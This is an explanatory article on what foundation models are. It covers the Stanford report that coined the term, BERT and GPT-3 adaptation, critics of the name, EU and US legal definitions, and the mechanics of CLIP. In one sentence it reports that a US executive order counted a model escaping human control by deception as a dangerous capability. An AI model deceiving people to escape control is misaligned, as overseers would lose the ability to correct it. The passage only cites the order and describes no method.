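# Foundation models and general intelligence: whether serving many tasks makes a model generally intelligent

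## What a foundation model is and where the name came from

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a very large and varied body of data, and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar are the language models behind chatbots, but others work with images, speech, computer code or proteins. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues. More than a hundred people at Stanford University wrote it and released it in August 2021, at the launch of a new research centre.

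The same model can underlie a search engine, a translation service and a program that sorts legal documents. People sometimes infer from this range of uses that the model is generally intelligent, as a person who could do all those jobs would be. Judging that inference requires knowing how much of the work the original model does and how much depends on what was added afterwards.

### Pretraining, transfer and adaptation

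In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Each task usually needed its own set of examples. To build a program that told favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, someone had to collect thousands of reviews, pay people to label them, and train a model on the result.

Transfer learning is an attempt to get more out of that effort by applying what a model has learned on one task to another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognise objects in photographs and then helps with recognising activities in videos. With neural networks, developers usually pretrain the network on a task they may not care about for its own sake, then adapt it to the one they do, called the downstream task. By 2021, computer-vision researchers had worked this way for at least a decade, often pretraining on ImageNet,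 a large collection of labelled photographs. The cost of the labels limited how far they could take this approach.

Self-supervised learning removes most of that cost because the training software makes the questions and answers from unlabelled data. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the language model that made the method standard. The team, working at Google, gathered about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Their software split the text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and hid a random 15% of them. For each hidden token, the model gave a probability to every one of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the true token.

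More precisely, the software replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues wanted to reduce the mismatch between training and the downstream tasks, where blank markers never appear.

A model can learn useful things by filling gaps in text. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the task with the fragment "I like ___ sprouts". Grammar rules out most words, but choosing "Brussels" requires knowing something about vegetables. A model that does well across billions of words must therefore have learned a good deal about how English works and something about the subjects people write about. Nobody has to prepare the answers, because the missing words are in the original text.

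Filling gaps in text has little use by itself, so the pretrained model is then adapted to other tasks. Devlin and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means further training that changes the pretrained parameters. To classify passages, they put one new layer on top of the model. The larger version of BERT turns a passage into a list of 1,024 numbers. The new layer multiplies that list by one row of weights per label and converts the results into probabilities. For a choice between two labels, such as favourable and unfavourable, this adds 2,048 weights to the 340 million pretrained parameters. They then trained all the parameters, old and new, on labelled examples of the task. Reproducing each result from the pretrained model took at most an hour on a single specialised processor.

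BERT beat the best earlier results on eleven language tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only about 2,500 labelled examples to learn from. BERT reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier system. Since 2,500 examples are too few to teach a model English, most of the knowledge it used must have come from pretraining.

However, Devlin and colleagues state that each of the eleven tasks has its own fine-tuned model, though all eleven start from the same pretrained parameters. The copy that sorts reviews cannot answer questions about a Wikipedia article because its last layer can output only review labels. Devlin and colleagues also note that the list of numbers summarising a passage is not a meaningful representation of it until the model is fine-tuned.

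Fine-tuning is only one form of adaptation. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, can be adapted with much less work. A user writes a prompt that describes the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. Adding "TL;DR" to the end of an article, for instance, improves a language model's summary of it. Methods between fine-tuning and prompting freeze nearly the whole model and train a small set of new parameters. They sometimes match full fine-tuning while updating a thousandth as many parameters. When a company builds a product, adaptation also includes the software around the model, such as filters for offensive output, rules about permitted answers, and a step that checks answers against documents.

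It is hard to say what a pretrained model can do by itself. Bommasani and colleagues raise this problem in their chapter on evaluation. If an adapted model scores well, the reason may be a strong foundation or clever adaptation, and you can't tell which from the score alone. They cite work that found a well-tuned prompt to be worth around 100 labelled training examples. They also mention that GPT-3 got much better at addition when the numbers in the prompt were written with commas. The model was the same in both cases, so the claim that it can add is about both the model and how it is prompted.

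### What the Stanford report claimed

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt, for example by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks". Their first examples are BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI model from 2021 that scores how well text fits an image.

Bommasani and colleagues do not claim a technical invention. They point out that neural networks and self-supervised learning had both existed for decades. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025), a review of the idea's use in particle physics, likewise says that the definition in essence describes transfer learning, which is not new. Bommasani and colleagues locate the novelty in scale and in how it changed the way researchers worked. Before 2019, they write, self-supervised language modelling was one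 specialism within language research. Afterwards, nearly everybody in the field built on it, and almost all of the best language systems were adapted from a handful of pretrained models.

They organise their account around two ideas, emergence and homogenization. They use "emergence" to mean that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone having built it in. In their view, it has increased over thirty years. In the machine learning of the 1990s, the way to do a task emerged from examples, but experts still chose which features of the data the program should use. In deep learning, which took off around 2010, the features emerged too. In foundation models, whole abilities emerged. Their main example is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to take on a task from a prompt, which they say its developers had neither trained for nor anticipated. GPT-2, its predecessor, was about a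 hundredth of the size and showed only slight signs of this ability.

Homogenization is the growing similarity of the methods and models underlying different applications. Over the same thirty years, researchers came to share first a few learning algorithms, then a few network designs, and finally the trained model. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, adds that homogenization extends to the datasets and to the organisations that can afford the training, which affects who holds power over AI. An improvement to a shared model benefits every application built on it, but the model's flaws affect them all too. Google Search, which had four billion users by the report's figure, was already using BERT as one of its signals.

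Emergence and homogenization together explain the report's mixture of excitement and alarm. The abilities of these models arise in ways that nobody designed and few people understand, and developers build the same few models into a great many products. The report's argument is mostly about this dependence. Its definition of a foundation model concerns what people can adapt a model to do after pretraining. The definition doesn't specify how well the model must perform, compare it with human beings, or mention intelligence. Bommasani and colleagues discuss systems that might match or exceed people across a broad class of cognitive tasks in a chapter on safety, as a possible future development, and the term "artificial general intelligence" appears there in a footnote. GPT-3, their most impressive example, does what they call "a passable job" on a wide range of tasks.

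Anyone who infers general intelligence from the label "foundation model" is therefore adding an assumption that the people who coined the term left out. That assumption may be true of some models, but it needs its own evidence.

### Why "foundation"

*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes how the Stanford group chose the name. The group first considered existing terms, but found "large language model" too narrow, because the class also included models of images and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. The group then spent several weeks debating a long list of new names, including "pluripotent model", "generalist model" and "universal model", and held a tournament in which everyone at the centre had a say.

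According to the report, "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" convey that one model can serve many downstream tasks, but the report rejects both names because they hide that the model is unfinished and needs adaptation. A general-purpose tool is ready to use, while a foundation needs a house built on it before anyone can live there. Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre, used the same image in an interview for Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021): "it’s just the foundation, it’s not the entire house".

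Bommasani and Liang also insist on "foundation" over "foundational". The adjective would imply that the models supply fundamental principles, and they do not claim or believe that such models alone are the foundation of AI. They add that "shaky" can describe a foundation but does not fit with "foundational".

Later usage has not kept to these distinctions. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", the kind of name the Stanford group had rejected, and its *Recital 97* describes such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the centre, now has a glossary entry, *What are Foundation Models?*, which calls a foundation model a "single, multipurpose base". The European wording in particular requires the model itself to perform many tasks competently, whereas in 2021 a model qualified if people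 could adapt it to many tasks. The change is partly justified, because models did become more usable without adaptation after 2021. But a reader who meets the word today may well take it in the newer sense and wrongly assume that BERT, or any other model that needs fine-tuning for every task, can perform many tasks competently without it.

### Objections to the name

Critics responded within days, at a workshop that the Stanford centre held in the same month as the report. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, said there that the models were "castles in the air". In his written reply, *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) likes the idea of training big generic models and fine-tuning them, and recalls that his own group did something similar for object detection in 2014. But he questions the suggestion that language models could be the base for AI research as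 a whole. He holds that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world. Because models trained on text have no such contact, he considers them useful but ungrounded.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Malik allows that he may be attacking a stronger claim than the report intended, and Bommasani and Liang disown that claim outright. They also reply that some foundation models do have a link to the world outside text, since CLIP learns from captioned images and MERLOT from videos with transcribed speech. This answers the narrow complaint that the models learn only from text. It doesn't answer the wider one, because looking at captioned pictures is still far from the experience Malik had in mind, of picking things up and finding out what happens.

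Marcus and Davis, in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, press on a different point, reliability. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both long-standing critics of the neural-network approach, start from what the word means elsewhere in computing. Someone who writes a word processor builds on an operating system, and can do so only because the operating system stores and retrieves files with essentially perfect reliability. A foundation for AI ought to offer something comparable, such as taking in new information and then using it dependably. GPT-3 did not. Asked to continue a story about a thirsty person who has poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it had the person drink the mixture and die. Large pretrained models, they conclude, "can do almost anything, at least enough for a proof of concept", and very little of it reliably. (They go on to list seven things that a general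 intelligence would need.)

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3, so its mistakes about fruit juice don't show what current models do. But when a model's range is impressive, it still makes sense to ask, as Marcus and Davis would, how often the model succeeds at each task in that range.

Marcus and Davis ask why the models were given so grand a name when, according to the report itself, "we do not fully understand the nature or quality of the foundation" these models provide, and nobody could yet say whether it was trustworthy. Bommasani and Liang reply that the word describes a role. They say that a foundation may be good or bad, that existing ones are shaky in significant ways, and that calling something a foundation is a reason to inspect it. This is a correct reading of the definition, but it was probably too hopeful about how people would hear the word, since few people call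 something a foundation if they doubt that it will hold.

Other critics cared less about the name's accuracy than about its effects. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, whom Marcus and Davis quote, called it a "PR stunt" because he thought it presented large language models as an inevitable part of any future for AI. According to Tech Brew, some also saw an attempt to give such models a clean slate while they were being heavily criticized for bias. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether "don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions about how to develop the models. Bommasani and Liang accept that a new name might bury older criticism, but argue that it ought to sharpen that criticism, because faults matter more in a model that so much depends on. These disputes don't bear on whether the models are intelligent, but they show that, from the first weeks, people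 on both sides saw that the name could lead the public to think more of the models than the definition warranted.

### Three meanings of "used for many tasks"

The phrase "used for many tasks" covers at least three different facts about a model, and they support very different conclusions about intelligence.

Reuse means that developers have adapted one pretrained model into many separate systems, each for its own task. Suppose somebody searches the web and then writes to a shop, whose software passes the message to the right department. One copy of BERT may have helped rank the search results, and another, which the shop's supplier fine-tuned, may have sorted the message, but neither copy could do the other's job. Reuse on this scale is good evidence that pretraining saves money and reduces the need for labeled data. The ability to do many tasks, however, belongs to the whole family of adapted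 systems and the people who adapted them.

Versatility is the range of tasks that one unchanged model performs acceptably. For example, a chat assistant can translate a menu and then help with a letter to the landlord without retraining. In *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) distinguish this mathematically from reuse. An ordinary trained model takes an input, such as a review, and returns a prediction. The models they study take an input *x* and a task *t*, and return a prediction for that task on that input with no further training. They count language models that take prompts but exclude BERT, although it was the first example in the Stanford report. They define these models by what a user can ask of them, so a model could give terrible answers on every task, or the same answer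 on all of them, and still qualify. Versatility in the sense that matters for intelligence also requires acceptable performance, which has to be measured task by task.

Skill acquisition means learning, during use, a task that the system was neither trained for nor adapted to. A person does this when she plays an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions. After some wasted moves she works out what the pieces do, and ten minutes later she plays quite well. Skill acquisition is her improvement over those ten minutes, and we could learn little about it from a list of games she already knew.

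GPT-3's in-context learning shows how hard it can be to tell versatility from skill acquisition. Schneider notes that it could complete "4+5 = " although nobody had trained it on mathematics as a task. The prompt may have taught it something, or its training text may have contained many sums and the prompt only triggered patterns it had already learned. Schneider also reports that its accuracy fell below 80% once the numbers had three digits, which looks more like reliance on learned patterns than a grasp of addition, though it does not settle the matter. It is difficult to be sure that any task is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

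Like BERT, a model can be reused very successfully yet do nothing useful on its own, and a very versatile model might still be poor at learning new skills. The following sections therefore test reuse, versatility and skill acquisition separately.

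## Deciding whether a model counts as a foundation model

The Stanford definition rests on broad training data and adaptability to many tasks, and it sets no number for either. To decide about a particular model, it helps to split the definition into four questions:

- How broad was the training data?
- How many distinct tasks have people adapted the model to?
- How little does each adaptation cost?
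- Do other people in fact build on it?

### Where the questions are vague

The breadth of training data has no standard unit of measurement. BERT is the definition's first example, yet its training text was all English and came only from books and Wikipedia. A large dataset isn't necessarily broad either, since billions of chess games would still cover only chess. In practice people judge breadth relative to a field. In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that a foundation model for their field should learn from many kinds of physical system. Such data is broad for physics but very narrow compared with the contents of the web.

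Counting the tasks a model can do is hard because the total depends on which list is used. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, looked at lists that European regulators might use. O*NET, a database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, with separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. It also has a coarser list of 300 work activities. The same model could therefore do thousands of tasks by the first list and a few dozen by the second. Uuk and colleagues also discuss a proposal to set the threshold at around ten tasks from an official EU list, but no such list exists.

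They add that a count also needs a standard of performance, since a crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, badly.

The definition doesn't limit how much work adaptation may take. Writing a prompt takes almost no effort, and fine-tuning BERT took an hour at most, though somebody also had to label the examples. With enough resources, a developer could retrain almost any network for almost any task, and if that counted as adaptation, the requirement would exclude almost no network. Choi and colleagues set a limit by ruling out retraining from scratch and changes to the model's structure. This rule suits physics models, but it would exclude BERT if the new output layer BERT needs for each task counts as a structural change.

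The question about use comes more from the reasons for the name than from the definition. The definition covers models that people *can* adapt. But when Bommasani and colleagues explain the word "foundation", they describe a common basis from which many task-specific models *are* built, and they call the class distinctive for its sociological impact. On that reading, a model that a company has built but never released or used is not yet a foundation model, and it could become one without any change to its parameters. Use is also hard to measure. On Hugging Face, where developers share models, the page for OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14-336*, one version of CLIP, has shown 5.3 million downloads in a month but only 20 fine-tuned versions and four adapters (small add-on modules). Many people clearly run the model, but it is unclear how many have built something new from it.

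### Six cases

**An ImageNet-trained ResNet.** ResNet is a 2015 network design for images, which developers commonly trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It meets the criteria of easy adaptation and wide use, since computer-vision researchers had been fine-tuning ImageNet models for years before anyone spoke of foundation models. It is weaker on breadth, because it learned only to sort photographs into a fixed set of categories. Bommasani and colleagues think that predicting parts of the input teaches a model more than such limited labels can. The labels alone do not disqualify it, because the definition only says that training "generally" uses self-supervision. It is a borderline case, and "forerunner" is probably the best word for it. Hardly anyone took ResNet's many uses as a sign of general intelligence, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a foundation model's many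 uses as one.

**BERT** counts as a foundation model because most language researchers were soon building on it with little effort. Its training text was broad enough for their field.

**CLIP** counts as a foundation model. It needs less adaptation than BERT, because a user can often give it a new sorting task by writing down the category names. Others have also built it into quite different products. According to *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion V2 uses OpenCLIP, an openly available version of the model, and another CLIP model was then the third most downloaded on Hugging Face.

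Suppose a model predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. Even if it works for millions of proteins, it performs only one task, so on this description it isn't a foundation model. But suppose its developers pretrain it on protein sequences, much as Google pretrained BERT on sentences, and biologists then adapt it to predict shapes, the effects of mutations and which molecules will bind to a protein. It would then be a foundation model for proteins, though it still could not classify everyday text such as film reviews.

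Whether a weather or time-series model sold as a "foundation model" counts as one depends on which tasks it has been adapted to, and buyers should ask what those are. A weather model that only forecasts weather does not count, however much data its developers used. If they have also adapted it with little effort to forecast air pollution and wave heights, it can reasonably be called a foundation model within its field. Tasks are hardest to count for time-series models, which extend any sequence of measurements into the future, because forecasting electricity demand and forecasting shoe sales could be considered two tasks or one.

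Choi and colleagues think researchers in the physical sciences now use the label too freely, often without showing that a model can handle new kinds of problem. One of their examples is Poseidon, a model for simulating physical systems. They consider it promising, but nobody had shown that it worked across different tasks and boundary conditions. They also mention the Fourier Neural Operator, a network that learns to solve equations of physics. A pretrained version can transfer to other equations, but only with resource-intensive fine-tuning. They leave open whether any existing model meets their own definition.

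**A current frontier language model** counts as a foundation model, since the answer to every question is yes. Developers usually train such a model further to follow instructions before releasing it, so part of the adaptation is already done, and users do the rest through their prompts. The protein model is in the same category. If both deserve the label, it can't be a claim about general ability, because the language model can discuss nearly any subject while the protein model handles only proteins.

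### The European definition

A regulator needs a firmer boundary than this, because companies have to know whether the rules apply to them. Under Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", perform competently across many tasks, as Recital 97 describes, and be something developers can build into a variety of downstream systems. The Act gives no test for generality or competence. Earlier drafts were looser. Uuk and colleagues thought the 2022 draft wording might cover even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% were unsure.

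The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission decided that it could not list every task such a model must perform, so it used these two properties, which are easier to check. It chose language because models use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and in its view no other kind of output allows this as widely.

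The number comes from a recital of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of self-supervised training should count as general. For many language models, a good approximation of the training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission checked the figure against eight unnamed models of roughly that size, and the results show how rough the measure is. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters came in below the line, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and one with only 600 million parameters came in above it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

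The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions both ways. A speech-transcription model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A weather model of the same size does not meet the criterion. A general language model of that size, trained on text from across the internet, would probably count as general-purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

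Qualifying as "general-purpose" does not show that a model is generally intelligent. A language model with a billion parameters can qualify with a hundredth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the Commission's test involves no comparison with human beings.

Under the same guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Nearly all fine-tuning falls far below that. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer the duties.

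### The American definition and what became of it

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model". In wording close to Stanford's, it required broad training data, generally self-supervision, and use across a wide range of contexts. It then added two conditions. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, and it must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model that met the definition counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

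The definition therefore covered only dangerous foundation models, so breadth alone did not qualify a model. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used the term in a study of models whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 uses a different term, "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this order does not define the term and leaves officials to do so with a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. At least as the order describes it, the American approach now classifies models by a single kind of ability instead of their range of uses.

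### Why CLIP falls outside the law's category

CLIP, one of the three founding examples of a foundation model, very probably isn't a general-purpose AI model under the Commission's criterion. The guidelines offer a second way to estimate compute, for developers who know their hardware: multiply the number of processors by the training time in seconds, by the processor's peak speed, and by the share of that speed actually achieved. OpenAI trained its largest CLIP model of the transformer type for 12 days on 256 Nvidia V100 processors. A V100 peaks at about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at reduced precision, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its own examples. That gives

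256 × 1,036,800 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

or about a sixth of the threshold. The largest CLIP model built on a ResNet took 18 days on 592 of the same processors, which comes to about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP. It would have crossed the line only if the processors had run at nearly 90% of their theoretical peak throughout, which is unlikely.

The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), compared the final guidelines with an earlier working paper that had suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP. Both CLIP models would have met that threshold but still failed on output, because CLIP returns only a score, not text or pictures.

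BERT falls short of the compute threshold by a much wider margin. With 340 million parameters, it would have had to train on about 49 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, but its whole training text was 3.3 billion words.

An advocate for CLIP could still appeal to the exception for models that miss the criterion but competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The argument has some merit because CLIP can sort pictures by species, style or place. A sceptic would answer that these are all one task, matching a picture to a text, with different lists of names. The European Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment. Its examples of narrow image models, one that sharpens pictures and one that fills in missing parts, suggest that it would agree with the sceptic, though both are much narrower than CLIP.

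The definitions differ because they were written for different purposes. The Stanford group wanted a word for models on which many other systems depend, and CLIP fits that description even if it can do little alone. The European legislators were writing duties for companies that sell models that can do many things themselves, and the Commission took the ability to generate content as the sign of that. An image generator can therefore meet the Commission's criterion even though the CLIP model inside it, which interprets the user's prompt, does not.

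## How CLIP works and how one model comes to serve many tasks

CLIP cannot generate images, but it can work as part of an image generator. Following the one calculation it performs helps show how this works and how much of its range of uses comes from CLIP itself.

### Two encoders and a score

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version, the image encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 square patches and combines their contents into 1,024 numbers. A final matrix multiplication, called the projection, reduces these to 768. The text encoder reads up to 77 tokens and also outputs 768 numbers.

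Because both lists have the same length, a program can compare them. It uses the cosine similarity of the image embedding *u* and the text embedding *v*:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, treating each list as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula contains no categories such as dogs or cars, so the result depends only on where the encoders place the picture and the text.

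OpenAI's team trained both encoders on images with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how the team collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. For variety, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. Nobody labelled the images for training. One caption in the paper's illustration is "Pepper the aussie pup", which resembles an owner's description more than a category label.

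The team first trained a model to produce each caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, not their order. Predicting the exact wording is hard because many captions could suit the same picture. The team therefore gave the simpler model the easier task of picking the right caption from a set, which made learning another four times as efficient.

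### The grid and the loss

Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, embeds every image and every text, and computes the similarity of each image to each text. The results form a square grid of about 1.07 billion numbers. The 32,768 numbers on the diagonal compare images with their own captions, and the rest compare images with captions from other pairs.

The training procedure raises the similarities on the diagonal relative to the rest. Write *sᵢⱼ* for the similarity of image *i* to text *j*, *N* for the number of pairs in the batch, and τ (tau) for a positive number called the temperature. The quantity to minimise, the symmetric contrastive loss, is

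L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction, computed along a row of the grid, is the probability that the model gives to the true caption of image *i* among all the captions in the batch. The second, computed down a column, is the probability it gives to the true image for caption *i*. The loss is symmetric because it weights the two directions equally. If the model gave every true match a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. If all the similarities were equal, each fraction would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be log 32,768, or about 10.4.

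The temperature, τ, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Dividing the cosines by a smaller τ makes the differences between them larger. Training adjusts τ along with the encoders' parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, which multiplies the similarities by about 14, and capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable without a limit. The released models multiply by 100, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's page for the code.

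The loss counts every pair off the diagonal as a mismatch, which is sometimes wrong. If two photographs in a batch show stop signs, each caption may suit both. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave a mathematical explanation of why the method still works. They assume that an image and its caption share some content, such as the stop sign, and are otherwise unrelated, so the caption doesn't mention the blue sky in the photograph. They also assume that some pair of encoders can tell different shared contents apart. They prove that a model whose loss is close to the best achievable will match new images to text about their shared content, and that a loss based on squared errors doesn't guarantee this. The proof covers only what images and captions have in common, and the encoders can learn little about things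 that captions rarely mention.

### Classifying with names alone

Radford and colleagues observe that each training step is already a classification problem, with 32,768 classes that the captions define and one image per class. Zero-shot classification, which means sorting inputs into named classes without labelled examples, replaces those captions with sentences that the user writes:

1. Write one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".
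2. Turn each sentence into an embedding with the text encoder. This needs doing only once, however many pictures follow.
3. Turn the picture into an embedding with the image encoder.
4. Compute the similarity of the picture to each sentence and choose the highest.

To report probabilities as well, a program applies the row formula from the loss to the similarities. Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.28 to "a photo of a dog", 0.22 to "a photo of a cat" and 0.20 to "a photo of a horse". The formula multiplies these by 100 to get 28, 22 and 20, raises *e* to each power, and divides each result by their total. Dividing all three results by *e*²⁸ leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives simpler terms of 1, *e*⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025 and *e*⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003, which total about 1.0028. "Dog" receives 99.7% of the probability, "cat" 0.25% and "horse" 0.03%.

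Without the scaling, the same similarities would give 35%, 33% and 32%. With the temperature used at the start of training, "dog" would get 57%. The 99.7% comes from a gap of 0.06 between two cosine similarities and a multiplier that the team capped to keep training stable. It is good for ranking the labels on the list, but it isn't the probability that the photograph shows a dog.

The wording of the sentences matters too. A bare class name can be ambiguous, because "crane" may mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Captions on the internet are seldom a single word. Radford and colleagues found that adding "a photo of a" helped, as did adding "a type of pet" for a set of pet pictures. For ImageNet they wrote 80 templates and averaged the embeddings. Together, the wording and the averaging raised accuracy by almost five percentage points.

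Later researchers used other models to write the class descriptions. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes methods in which GPT-3 writes a description of each class, and one for medical images in which ChatGPT lists the symptoms of a disease. Replacing scientific names of species with common English ones also improves accuracy. But some of the gain from descriptions may have little to do with their content, since a method called WaffleCLIP got comparable results by adding random words to the class names.

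### When none of the labels fits

If all three similarities in the example above were 0.10 lower, at 0.18, 0.12 and 0.10, the probabilities would not change, because the formula depends only on the differences between similarities. So a picture that resembles none of the labels can still get 99.7% for one of them.

The same thing follows from OpenAI's published example, in which CLIP compares a picture of a diagram with the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and gives them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.42% and 0.30%. If a user removes "a diagram", the other two similarities don't change, and the formula divides the whole probability between them in the same proportion as before. The probability for "a dog" becomes 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.30), or about 58%, and the probability for "a cat" becomes about 42%.

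Radford and colleagues list as a limitation that CLIP can only choose from the labels it is given, whereas a system that writes captions could produce a description nobody had listed. A user can reject any picture whose similarity to every label falls below a set minimum, but somebody has to choose that minimum and check it on suitable pictures.

The person who writes the list of categories therefore shapes the result. According to OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14*, the information page for ViT-L/14, the company sorted photographs of faces using a list that included crime-related categories and animals. The errors differed by race and gender, and these differences shifted when the company changed the categories. Radford and colleagues report that adding the label "child" sharply reduced the number of young people the model put in the offensive categories.

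### Uses that need no further training

In image search, the reverse of zero-shot classification, the user supplies one text and a program ranks many pictures by their similarity to it. CLIP computes the embeddings, but someone has to assemble the collection, embed all of it in advance and store the results. At two bytes per number, the embeddings of a million pictures take up about 1.5 gigabytes. For collections of billions, the instructions for *open_clip*, an open version of CLIP's code, refer users to a separate program. On its page for ViT-L/14, OpenAI advises against using the model for image search, even in a restricted setting, unless someone has first tested it thoroughly on that kind of material with a fixed set of classes.

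Other groups have used the same score to choose training data. A program collects pictures and their captions from the web, computes CLIP's similarity for each pair, and discards the pairs that score low. The non-profit LAION used this method to build LAION-400M, a public dataset the same size as OpenAI's private one, and later the larger LAION-5B. Filtering by CLIP's score therefore affected which pictures later models learned from, including the openly available versions of CLIP that others trained on LAION's data.

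### Uses that need more training

For a linear probe, a developer keeps the image encoder frozen and trains a simple classifier on its output. She runs labelled pictures through the encoder and records the 1,024 numbers that it produces for each, before the projection. She then fits a formula that multiplies those numbers by one set of weights per class and adds a constant. With ten classes, that makes

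10 × (1,024 + 1) = 10,250

fitted numbers. The image encoder underneath has roughly 300 million parameters, none of which change. The count grows with the number of classes: OpenAI's sample code fits a probe for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, on a smaller CLIP model that outputs 512 numbers, which takes 51,300 fitted numbers and 50,000 labelled images.

A linear probe and a zero-shot classifier are closely related. Radford and colleagues point out that the embeddings of the class sentences act as the weights of a linear classifier. For ten classes, the text encoder of ViT-L/14 produces 7,680 weights from ten sentences, and none of them has to be fitted. A linear probe instead learns its weights from labelled examples and does not use the text encoder.

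Fine-tuning CLIP produces a new model and, when labelled data is scarce, can damage what CLIP learned in pretraining. According to *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), researchers therefore usually leave CLIP frozen and train a small component beside it. One option is an adapter attached to either encoder. Another is prompt tuning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with lists of numbers adjusted during training. Sixteen lists of 768 numbers each contain 12,288 fitted numbers, about as many as in the ten-class probe, but the lists no longer correspond to readable words.

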